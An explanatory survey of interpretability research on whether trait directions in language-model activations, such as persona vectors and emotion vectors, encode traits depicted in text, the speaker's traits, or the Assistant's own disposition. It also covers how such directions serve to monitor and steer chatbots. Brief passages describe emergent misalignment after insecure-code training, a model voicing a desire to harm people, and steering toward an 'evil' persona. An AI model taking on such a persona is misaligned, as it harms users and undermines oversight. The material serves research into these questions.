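# Experiments that separate depicted traits from enacted traits in language model activations

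## What it means to depict a trait and to enact one

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text it produces can show cruelty, fear or dishonesty. Researchers often find that a trait like cruelty corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. They use these directions to monitor chatbots for bad behaviour and to change how chatbots behave. Whether either use makes sense depends on whether the direction tracks the cruelty of someone described in the text, of whoever is speaking, or of the chatbot itself.

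Suppose a user asks a chat model for a story, and the model writes about a cruel landlord, Mr Harrow, who cuts off a tenant's heating in January and enjoys it. Another user asks the model to play Mr Harrow, and in that role it tells the tenant to buy a coat. A third user asks for help with a letter about late rent, without requesting a story or a role, and the model replies that people who can't pay deserve to be cold.

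In the story, cruelty is a depicted trait because the text attributes it to someone, though the narrator may be humane. In the role-play and the reply about the letter, cruelty is an enacted trait because the speaker whose words the model is producing behaves cruelly. The speaker in the role-play is a played role, a character that a prompt assigns to the model. The speaker who insults the letter-writer is the Assistant, the default character a chat model replies as. The bearer of a trait is the person or character who has it in a given passage, so Mr Harrow is the bearer in the story and the role-play, and the Assistant is the bearer in the reply about the letter.

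First-person text can depict a trait, enact it, or do both. For example, a model might play a landlord who leaves his tenants without heating in January. If the landlord boasts about it, he both depicts and enacts cruelty. If he has since reformed and recounts it with shame, he depicts his own cruelty without enacting any. If he sweetly promises that the heating will be back tomorrow, knowing it won't be, he enacts cruelty without attributing it to anyone.

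There is good reason to expect one direction to be active in all the landlord cases, because a model that predicts text has to predict what people in the text will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what each of them wants. Knowing how cruel people talk helps a model write Mr Harrow's next line whether the line is dialogue in a story or the model's own turn in a chat, so one shared representation would serve both.

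### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Whether it is writing a story or an insult, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The system then draws one, appends it and repeats the process, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023).

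The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token, computes an update from that list and the lists for earlier tokens, and adds the update to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations that most trait experiments read. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per token, so a 200-token story about Mr Harrow yields 9,600 lists of that length. No number in these lists is reserved by design for the Assistant, and the same weights process the words of the narrator, the user and the landlord the model plays. But each token's activations also depend on everything before it, so they can carry information about who is speaking.

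### From activations to a trait direction

For illustration, pretend that a layer holds two numbers per token instead of thousands.

The simplest way to get a trait direction is a difference of means. Collect a pile of cruel passages and a pile of kind ones, average the activations over the tokens of each passage, average again within each pile, and subtract. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, slightly simplified:

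$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation of passage $x$ at layer $\ell$, $D^+$ is the pile of cruel passages, and $D^-$ is the pile of kind ones. If the cruel pile averages (3, 1) and the kind pile averages (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

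Projection measures how far a new passage lies along that direction:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A new passage with activations (2.5, 4) projects to 2.5, which is closer to the cruel average of 3 than to the kind average of 1. The second activation doesn't affect the projection, however large it is.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. It learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples and turns the result into a probability with the S-shaped function $\sigma$:

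$$P(\text{cruel}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

With $w$ = (2, 0) and $b$ = −4, the same passage gets σ(1), or a 73 percent chance of being cruel.

A probe uses whatever separates the labels, which may be little more than vocabulary. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) derived emotion directions from short stories about a character feeling a given emotion, written by a model that was told not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the method on new stories with a much cruder representation, the average of one fixed vector per word. On new topics, these averages identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent by chance. Because averaging ignores word order, it can't distinguish a landlord who frightens a tenant from a tenant who frightens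 a landlord. Accurate decoding of a trait is therefore not, on its own, evidence about who has it.

Difference of means and probes both need labelled passages. A sparse autoencoder does without them: it is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active parts out of a very large stock,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is now a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given token. A line of Mr Harrow's might come out as 4.1 parts threat plus 2.0 parts housing. Researchers supply the labels afterwards, by looking at the text on which a feature fires. Some features turn out to follow the speaker closely. *Many Are My Names* (2026) lists one, labelled as being Gemma, Google's language model, with a firing rate of 86.2 percent for the Assistant and 0.0 percent for a story.

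Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

With α = 1, a kind reply at (1, 1) moves to (3, 1), the cruel average. A negative α pushes the other way. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, set α to 2, which moves every token's activation by twice the distance between the kind and cruel averages. Activations differ in size between models and layers, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, instead scale the push to a fraction of the typical activation length so that push strengths are comparable across the models they study.

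### The persona-vectors pipeline

Much recent work on character traits gets its directions from a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which automates the collection of the two sets of examples. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises the method. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts it and gives the original counts.

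1. A frontier model receives the name of a trait and a short description. It writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. In Wu and Henriksson's version, one prompt for "evil" reads: "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering."
2. The model under study answers twenty of the questions under every prompt, ten times each. That makes 1,000 replies on each side. A typical question for "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. The other twenty questions serve for evaluation.
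3. A judge, which is another language model, scores how strongly each reply shows the trait, and the pipeline drops replies whose score doesn't match their prompt. Wu and Henriksson kept a reply only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 both for the trait and for coherence.
4. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each surviving reply, leaving out the system prompt and the question. The reason for averaging, as *SYNC* (2026) has it, is that a whole reply carries a persona and no single token does.
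5. They subtract the average of one side from that of the other, layer by layer. Whatever the sides have in common, such as topic and grammar, cancels.

Chen and colleagues then checked the result by adding the "evil" direction to a model's activations, which made the model talk about unethical acts. They also varied the system prompt from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the direction was active before the reply began, at a level that predicted how the model would answer. This is useful for monitoring, but it leaves unclear what the direction encodes, because at that point the model has read an instruction and has not yet enacted the trait. The projection could reflect either the instruction or the character the model is about to play.

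### What the subtraction leaves in

If the pipeline for cruelty uses a question about a tenant's heating, every reply on the cruel side has cruel content, follows an instruction to be cruel, and comes from a speaker who is being cruel. No reply on the kind side has any of these. Subtracting one side from the other cancels the tenant and the heating, but leaves content, instruction and performance combined because they never occur apart in this data.

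As a toy example, suppose the direction is the sum of three perpendicular parts of length 1, with $t$ for the described trait, $i$ for the instruction and $e$ for the enactment. A passage with all three parts projects to $3/\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. A humane narrator's story about Mr Harrow contains only $t$ and projects to $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58. That is a third of the full projection, although no speaker in the story is cruel and nobody told the model to be cruel. In practice, the parts may not be equal or perpendicular, and one may be missing, but the pipeline yields only their sum.

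Nadaf's method shows that the instruction alone can change a model's activations. The model wrote a reply under a neutral system prompt, then processed that reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in activations over it had to come from the description of the speaker. The activations did differ, and the difference was fairly consistent across four unrelated domains. Nadaf summarised it in each domain as a small set of directions, and these sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones 0.00078. This result doesn't measure how much the instruction contributes to an ordinary persona vector, but it rules out the assumption that averaging over reply tokens keeps only what the reply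 expresses.

The bearer of the trait can also vary within a single set of averaged replies. Kocielnik and colleagues print the prompts of their adapted version, which targets risk-taking. One template describes an AI assistant with a risk-seeking personality, and another asks the model to adopt the persona of someone deeply risk-seeking. In the terms used here, the first gives the trait to the Assistant and the second assigns a played role, and the average mixes them. The replies also differed in whose trait they showed. Asked about a free afternoon, one model talked about grabbing its trusty skateboard, while another first said that an AI has no free time and then imagined what a bold human might enjoy. This version had no judge, so both kinds of reply went into the mean. Chen and colleagues' judge could have removed the reply with the disclaimer, but it would have kept the one about the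 skateboard, because it scores how strongly a trait shows, regardless of whose it is. The judge used by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis* does separate replies that fully assume a role from replies that show some of the role while still identifying as an AI.

The recipe also requires the model to act out the trait. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but it refused whenever the word appeared in the system prompt, which left no cruel responses for the subtraction. A direction taken from a fine-tuned variant of the same model did work on the original, so the original did have a representation of evil, even though it would not act it out. Extraction doesn't always require a performance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained directions from models that were continuing third-person text about a malicious character named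 Alex, and those directions still steered the finished chat model.

These distinctions matter because the described trait, the instruction and the performance don't always seem to occur together outside the laboratory. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from trait descriptions, including their persona vector, changed how models rated themselves on questionnaires but not how they bet in games of risk.

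### Every reply as a character's

On one influential view, a chat model never speaks as itself. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is a text predictor continuing something like a script, in which one of the parts is a helpful assistant. On this account, a hostile outburst doesn't expose the model's real nature, because the underlying model has no authentic voice; it is "role-play all the way down". The model also keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than settling on one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues limited the argument to base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and they warned that further training might blur the line between the model and its characters. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing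 a self and having one.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to finished assistants. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm fire on text in which humans show those traits, and adding these features to the model's activations makes the Assistant show the same traits. They concede that this evidence may be skewed, since features carried over from human text may be the easiest to interpret, and they leave open whether something other than the Assistant also drives the model's behaviour.

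If this view is right, the Mr Harrow of the role-play and the Assistant who insults the letter-writer are both characters, and it makes no sense to ask which of them is sincere. We can still distinguish depicting from enacting, because that depends only on who is speaking in the text. We can also still distinguish an assigned character from the default one, and there is behavioural evidence that this distinction matters. Models trained on insecure code that nobody asked for start expressing a desire to harm people, but training on the same code doesn't have that effect when the user in the prompts explicitly requests insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

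## What each reading of a trait direction predicts

A direction that separates cruel replies from kind ones could encode any of four things:

- On the depiction reading, it encodes that the text attributes cruelty to someone, whoever is speaking.
- On the speaker reading, it encodes the cruelty of whoever is speaking at that point, whether that is the Assistant, a played role, the user or a character in a dialogue.
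- On the Assistant reading, it encodes a disposition of the Assistant and of no other character.
- On the shared-concept reading, it encodes a single concept of cruelty that the model uses both to tell of cruelty and to act cruelly. Information about who is cruel then has to sit somewhere else in the activations.

The depiction and shared-concept readings are easy to confuse because both predict that the direction is active throughout a story about Mr Harrow. They make different predictions about the landlord's false promise to restore the heating. Nobody in that passage describes him as cruel, so the direction should be inactive on the depiction reading and active on the shared-concept reading. An experimenter who uses such a passage has to include the fact that the heating is staying off without letting anyone comment on it. The reformed landlord's ashamed confession separates the speaker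 reading from the other two, because only on the speaker reading should the direction stay inactive while he talks about his own cruelty.

| Test | Depiction | Speaker | Assistant | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on third-person stories, test it on first-person speech | Works on boasts and confessions, fails on cruelty that nobody describes | Fails, unless the stories quote cruel speech | Fails | Works on described and undescribed cruelty |
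| Swap who speaks: a cruel landlord, then the tenant who accuses him | Active for both, if both describe the cruelty | Active for the landlord only | Active only if the Assistant, as itself, is the cruel party | Active for both |
| Narrate Mr Harrow, then play him | Active in the story; in the role-play, only where his lines describe cruelty | Active in the role-play only | Inactive in both | Active in both |
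| Steer ordinary replies, then stories about others | Stories gain cruel characters; replies mention cruelty without being cruel | Replies turn cruel; in stories, the narrator's tone and quoted speech do, but the plot doesn't | Replies turn cruel; stories stay the same | Both turn cruel |

A probe trained on stories will learn to separate them even if the direction under study is inactive on them. If the probe also works on first-person speech, the stories and the speech share at least one direction, but it may not be the one the persona-vectors pipeline extracted.

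Three of the readings each have a result that would clearly favour them. If the direction is active when the model plays Mr Harrow but inactive when a humane narrator describes him, that favours the speaker reading. If it is active when the Assistant insults the letter-writer but inactive when the model plays Mr Harrow saying the same words, that favours the Assistant reading. If a steered model keeps bringing up cruelty while treating the user decently, that favours the depiction reading.

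The shared-concept reading has no such result, because it predicts a positive outcome in every test. So does a mixture of separate parts for described and enacted cruelty, which the pipeline's subtraction can produce. To tell a mixture from a shared concept, researchers can build one direction from narrated cruelty alone and another from undescribed, enacted cruelty alone. If there is one concept, each direction should also work for the other kind of cruelty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran half of this test when they took a direction from third-person text about the malicious Alex and used it to steer a chat model. Their result counts against the Assistant reading, but if the text quoted Alex's speech, it is still consistent with the speaker reading.

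A direction's name doesn't establish what it encodes. The "Assistant Axis", whose name suggests the Assistant reading, separates a model's default Assistant from hundreds of roles it can play. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) tracked this axis in Qwen 3 32B, an open model, through a conversation that gradually draws the model into speaking as a conscious being. In one condition, they held the activations near the Assistant end of the axis only while the model was writing its own turns. During the user's turns, values along the axis were nearly the same with and without this intervention. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model reuses the axis to represent the user while the user is speaking, as the speaker reading predicts. However, they tested one conversation with one model, and the user's messages increasingly ask about the model's inner experience, so a direction that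 tracked the topic could give the same values.

### Single and double dissociation

Most of these tests look for a dissociation, in which a manipulation affects one measure but not another. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what we can infer from a dissociation, and Davies reviews the standard cases in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This single dissociation fitted the dominant model of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, because HM could have lost only the later stage. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then studied KF, who could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury but learned new material normally. Together, HM and KF form a double dissociation,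 which the one-route model can't explain.

A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one measure may be more sensitive than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read. Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact.

Steering experiments have the same problem. Suppose steering with a cruelty direction makes the Assistant's replies nasty but barely changes its stories. This result fits the Assistant reading, but a single shared concept could also produce it. Ordinary replies contain almost no cruelty, so a judge will notice the first insult, whereas many stories already have a villain, and one more cruel act hardly changes the score. A shared concept could also produce the opposite result, if safety training keeps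 the replies polite under steering strong enough to darken the stories.

Even a double dissociation can be a resource artefact if researchers only compare each patient's scores on the two tasks. Shallice imagined one damaged system that supports both tasks. Performance on one task withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the other declines steadily. A mildly injured patient may then do better on the resilient task, and a severely injured patient better on the other, although both have damage to the same system. A single system of this kind can't produce a crossover between patients, where patient A beats patient B on one task and B beats A on the other, because the patient with more damage should never do better on either task.

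A steering test has to compare the two directions on each measure. The "enacted" direction should change replies more than the "narrated" direction does, and the narrated direction should change stories more than the enacted one does. It isn't enough for the enacted direction to change replies more than stories and the narrated direction to change stories more than replies. If both directions were only pushing on one concept, the stronger push would have the larger effect on both measures.

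*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a crossover of this kind in language models. Changing the length of activations cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4 percent, while changing their direction by a matched amount cut it by 1.6 percent. But the change in direction had the larger effect on the model's general prediction error.

### What a crossover still leaves open

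Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. They also objected that the standard inference from dissociations to separate processes assumes selective influence, meaning that each manipulation affects only one process. Steering is unlikely to meet this assumption, because a vector added at one layer can alter everything the later layers compute.

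Their replacement is the reversed association, which Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, state formally. Let $t_1$ be the cruelty score for replies and $t_2$ the score for stories. If both depend on one process of strength $p$, then

$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p)$$

Suppose that each function is monotonic, so that it only ever rises or only ever falls as $p$ increases. The two scores must then either always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association is a set of conditions in which they do both:

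$$t_1(v_1) > t_1(v_2) \;\text{ and }\; t_2(v_1) > t_2(v_2)$$
$$t_1(v_3) > t_1(v_4) \;\text{ and }\; t_2(v_3) < t_2(v_4)$$

To rule out a single process with monotonic effects, an experimenter would need one pair of conditions in which replies and stories both become crueller, and another pair in which one becomes crueller and the other kinder. If the experimenter assumes that both scores rise with $p$, the second pair is enough.

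Monotonicity is a risky assumption for steering because strong steering can make text incoherent, so a cruelty score can rise with steering strength and then fall. If replies break down at a strength where stories are still getting crueller, one shared concept will produce a reversed association. The comparison is only safe at strengths where both scores are still rising. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes are independent. In their counterexample, a score is the sum of $p_1$ and $p_2$, where $p_2 = -p_1^2$. The score $p_1 - p_1^2$ rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls, even though the first process completely determines the second.

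A double dissociation can also occur between two processes that share nearly all their components. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. They form a perfect double dissociation, even though the same digestive system handles both foods and only some late chemistry differs. A language model could likewise have one concept of cruelty that feeds two small components, one for conversation and one for narration. Damage to either component would then look like evidence for two concepts.

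*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such sharing in language models. It describes switching off attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, until models answered like patients with different types of aphasia. The sets of heads behind different types had 517 heads in common, compared with 165 expected by chance.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In their 1998 conference paper *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with only one mechanism and explained them as the tails of a bell curve. An experimenter who tries forty traits and reports the two that cross over may also be reporting chance results.

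Dissociations are still useful. Davies replies to the critics that a double dissociation shifts support towards whichever theory explains it best, and was never a proof. Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be powerful if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. A good example would be a direction that responds to faint cruelty in the speaker but not at all to extreme cruelty in a story, because that would be hard to explain by differences in sensitivity.

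### If the Assistant is a character too

A more basic objection is that enacted traits may not be distinct from depicted ones. If the Assistant is itself a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, then the model is depicting a character both when it replies to a user and when it narrates Mr Harrow, so enacting a trait would be a special case of depicting one.

But speaking as a character still serves a different function from speaking about one. When the model speaks as Mr Harrow, a representation of his cruelty has to shape what he says to the tenant, including lines in which he hides it. If the model is narrating instead, the same information has to shape what the narrator reports about him, but should not change how the narrator behaves. An intervention can distinguish these functions whether or not the speaker is fictional. The objection therefore doesn't rule out any of the four readings,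 although it makes the Assistant reading a claim about one particular character.

A separate question is whether the Assistant differs from other characters the model speaks as. The essay *role playing vs self modelling* argues that it does, using John F. Kennedy as the contrast. A model that takes itself to be Kennedy will soon meet coding problems and a Python interpreter, which make no sense for a president in the 1960s, whereas one that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find users, tools and memory files where it expects them. Training should therefore favour the Assistant as a self-model because it is more accurate. Interpretability researchers haven't found clear internal differences between the Assistant and other characters, but the essay gives this little weight. It argues that a man who comes to believe he is Jesus would presumably keep the same representations of the world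 and change only what "self" refers to, so the difference in a model could be small and in an unexpected place. This is a reasonable warning about null results, but it isn't evidence that the difference exists.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant is at least unusual among characters. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message that offered one task for heads and another for tails, and stopped just before saying how the coin had landed. In one version, heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It favored the preferred task across 50 variants, including ones with the sides swapped, while the same model before post-training typically stayed near even odds. So the Assistant's preferences can affect words that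 the Assistant isn't speaking. This complicates tests of the Assistant reading, because a disposition of the Assistant could affect stories and be mistaken for a shared concept.

### Having a state, attributing one and playing one

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. Williams sets consciousness aside and asks whether language models have states that function like pleasure and pain. Williams concludes that current methods can't distinguish these states from preferences, judgements about what is good, beliefs about someone's feelings, or role-play.

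The existing evidence mostly meets only what Williams calls thin criteria. Researchers find an internal direction with a positive and a negative end, and it responds systematically to good and bad situations. An actor's beliefs about an injured character would also meet these criteria, because they closely follow the character's pain even though the actor feels none.

Two of the studies that Williams examines show how this happens. Ren and colleagues pasted pairs of conversations into a model's context, labelled as if the model had taken part in them, and asked it which had made it happier. A probe on the activations predicted the answers with 82.9 percent accuracy, close to the 84.6 percent of a model fitted directly to the choices. But the question presupposes that the model can be happy, and Williams points out that this may prompt the model to play a character who can. Ren and colleagues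 also let models end conversations, and the models were more likely to leave the ones they rated as unhappy. A learned judgement that some topics are inappropriate would explain both the ratings and the decisions to leave.

Han and colleagues trained a small model on a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty, then extracted directions for the two outcomes. Pushing activations towards the penalty direction made models express self-doubt, backtrack and refuse more often. Williams replies that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of a losing position without much displeasure. He suggests what is in effect a speaker swap for welfare, checking whether the direction also responds when the model observes *someone else* succeed or fail.

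These studies lack evidence of what Williams calls "mineness". Being in a bad mood differs from thinking that a friend is in one, accepting a girlfriend's word that you are in one, and pretending to be in one. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues don't mark this difference, because the model uses the same ones for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. Williams doesn't treat the overlap as proof that models lack valence, since human brains probably reuse some machinery too and something else could mark a state as the model's own. An emotion vector does make the model *act* on the emotion when the Assistant is speaking, but role-play would have that effect as well. The difference in function between speaking as a character and speaking about one therefore doesn't show whether the model has a state or is playing it.

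Williams proposes four experiments:

1. In the painkiller test, a model chooses among three buttons whose effects it doesn't know. One pushes its activations towards the positive end of a candidate valence direction, one towards the negative end, and one does nothing. If the direction is valence, the model should repeat the positive button, and should seek it more when it starts from a negative state. It writes no text between choices, or only fixed filler, so that it can't infer its state from its own words.
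2. In the reward-learning test, an untrained model explores the maze without any verbal feedback. The experimenters steer it positively after good moves and negatively after bad ones, then stop steering and see whether it still seeks the good tiles. They can afterwards reverse the rewards.
3. In the persona-dependence test, the experimenters steer the model towards a philosopher or a real estate agent and measure its apparent pleasure in abstract debate. Williams would count a change as evidence of role-play and stability as evidence of a state that belongs to the model.
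4. In the ambiguity test, the model interprets texts that it normally reads as good or bad news about equally often. Animals in a bad state tend to take ambiguous cues pessimistically, and negative steering should have the same effect if the direction works like a mood.

Only the persona-dependence test examines whose state it is. The others test whether the state has the effects of valence, and a model could pass them by playing a character well enough. Williams concedes this for the ambiguity test, since a model playing someone in a bad mood would also expect the worst. It seems equally true of the button test, because a model playing someone in pain would press the button for relief. It would be more informative to combine the tests by giving the same model the buttons or the ambiguous texts under several personas. If the results didn't change with the persona, none of the four readings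 would fit, because the state would belong to the model regardless of who was speaking.

### What persona-based minds would require

Beckmann and Butlin need much the same experiments for a different purpose. They ask which entity would be the mind if a language model had one, and they take three answers seriously. The mind could be the model as it runs through a single conversation. It could be the part of a conversation governed by one persona, meaning a stable set of values and traits that recurs across contexts. A change of persona would then bring a new mind. Or it could be the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, and the same mind would then reappear in every conversation with that persona.

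Both persona-based answers depend on finding mind-like states that persona vectors control and that change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite a direction, identified by Gilg and colleagues, that encodes how much a model likes a task. In the default Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing. This rules out the Assistant reading for that direction. A persona view would also need the direction to behave differently than it does under the evil persona when the Assistant tells a story about someone who loves phishing. Otherwise, the direction encodes the tastes of whoever is being discussed and can't be used to tell which persona is active.

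The change must also affect more than the model's words. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which they regard as shallow profiles on top of a persona. They rely on *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changes what it asserts but has little effect on what it represents as true. Personas also need natural boundaries if a mind is to reappear across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence of these boundaries for the Assistant and for the evil persona that emerges after training on insecure code.

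If the Assistant Axis represents the user while the user is talking, it is unclear how the model's own persona survives those turns. In a second small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had begun speaking as a conscious being and edited its stored activations towards the Assistant, only at the positions of its own past turns. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. The persona seems to persist because the model attends to its own earlier turns, even if nothing maintains it during the user's turns.

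If apparent pleasures and preferences turn out to change with the persona, Williams would take this as a sign of role-play, since an actor keeps a part in mind, whereas human personalities don't usually depend on one explicit representation. On the persona views, the same result would show that the states belong to the persona, which is the mind in question. Both sides predict the same measurements, so the persona-dependence test can't distinguish between them.

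## Separating the speaker from the person who has the trait

The persona-dependence test that Williams proposes changes the character a model plays. A simpler experiment keeps the character fixed and changes the text, independently varying who is speaking, who has the trait, and which grammatical person the sentence uses. This is awkward in English because the three usually change together. Mr Harrow uses "I" when he talks about his own cruelty, and his tenant uses "he". Comparing first-person with third-person sentences therefore changes both the pronoun and whether the speaker has the trait.

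### Eight matched sentences

Two tricks pull the pronoun and the bearer apart. People can talk about themselves in the third person ("your landlord"), and they can say "I" in a sentence about what somebody else did. With one deed that either party could have done, this gives eight sentences:

| Speaker | Bearer | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Harrow | Mr Harrow | I left the dog out in the snow for fun. | Your landlord left the dog out in the snow for fun. |
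| Mr Harrow | Tenant | I know my tenant left the dog out in the snow for fun. | My tenant left the dog out in the snow for fun. |
| Tenant | Tenant | I left the dog out in the snow for fun. | Your tenant left the dog out in the snow for fun. |
| Tenant | Mr Harrow | I know my landlord left the dog out in the snow for fun. | My landlord left the dog out in the snow for fun. |

Each sentence follows a label naming its speaker. Where the speaker is also the bearer, the sentence reads as a boast.

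A direction that encodes described cruelty should be active on all eight sentences. One that encodes the speaker's cruelty should be active on the four boasts, with or without "I". One that merely responds to "I" near something nasty should be active on every sentence in the "I" column. With only "I left the dog out" and "My landlord left the dog out", researchers can't distinguish a speaker direction from a pronoun detector, because both would be active on the first sentence and inactive on the second.

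The sentence "I left the dog out in the snow for fun" also appears twice, word for word, from different speakers. If activation along the direction differs between the two, the direction is tied to a particular character. To test whether that character is the Assistant, one of the speakers must be the Assistant.

In a chat, "I" is an even less reliable sign of what the model is enacting. Users often use "I" to describe their own feelings. If the model writes a story with a first-person narrator, the narrator's "I" appears in the Assistant's turn but doesn't refer to the Assistant. The Assistant can also enact cruelty without using "I", as when it tells the letter-writer that people who can't pay deserve to be cold.

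### How much the pronoun explains

Each sentence also needs a harmless version, such as "I left the dog at home with some water", because pronouns and speaker labels shift activations by themselves. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) made this kind of comparison for a pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open models. Their dataset has first-person and third-person versions of every sentence, along with control sentences about topics such as fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations.

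Ferrara built one direction from the first-person sentences and one from the third-person sentences, then compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.63 to 0.73 in three models, so most of the direction concerns pain, regardless of who is in pain. But relative to controls in the same grammatical person, first-person pain sentences projected about twice as far as third-person ones (6.0 versus 2.9 in Llama-3.1-8B). The pronoun accounts for only part of this difference. A randomly chosen first-person sentence projected further than a third-person one 80 to 86 percent of the time for pain sentences, compared with 58 to 63 percent for controls. Chance would be 50 percent in both cases.

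Ferrara concludes that the direction carries information about whose pain it is. That's plausible, but the factor of two overstates the evidence if the direction was computed from first-person sentences. With a cosine of 0.73, an equally strong third-person difference would project only 73 percent as far, which alone gives a ratio of about 1.4. The rest could reflect something other than whose pain it is. Someone who says "I'm in pain" will probably go on talking about it, and the model's activations could reflect that prediction about the text to come.

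### Emotion directions from stories

The most thorough attempt to separate speakers from bearers is the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write twelve one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion $e$ is its average minus the average over all the emotions:

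$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The "afraid" direction therefore contrasts being afraid with being proud, bored or furious, rather than with being unemotional. Sofroniew and colleagues then found the directions along which activations varied most in a set of dialogues without any emotion, and removed these from every emotion direction. Most of their measurements come from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

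The paper describes the stories as third-person, but its prompt asked for a mix of first-person and third-person narration, and its printed examples include both. In one, a nervous character narrates his own wait outside a coach's office, and in another the narrator describes Priya drumming her fingers. Only the first narrator is the person who has the trait. The average includes both kinds of story, so the way these directions were made doesn't show whether they track speakers or characters.

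The arrangement of the emotion vectors doesn't show much about whose emotion they represent either. Vectors for related emotions point in similar directions, and the main axes of variation roughly match pleasantness and intensity, as in human psychology. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories on Gemma-2-27b, a model without assistant training, and recovered the core results. Much of the arrangement was already present in the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it takes any context into account, and those vectors can't represent which person in a story is afraid.

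### Prompts where the user and the Assistant should differ

If a user is sad and the Assistant replies with sympathy, an active "sad" direction could reflect the user's emotion or the Assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two emotions should differ. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing to worry about.

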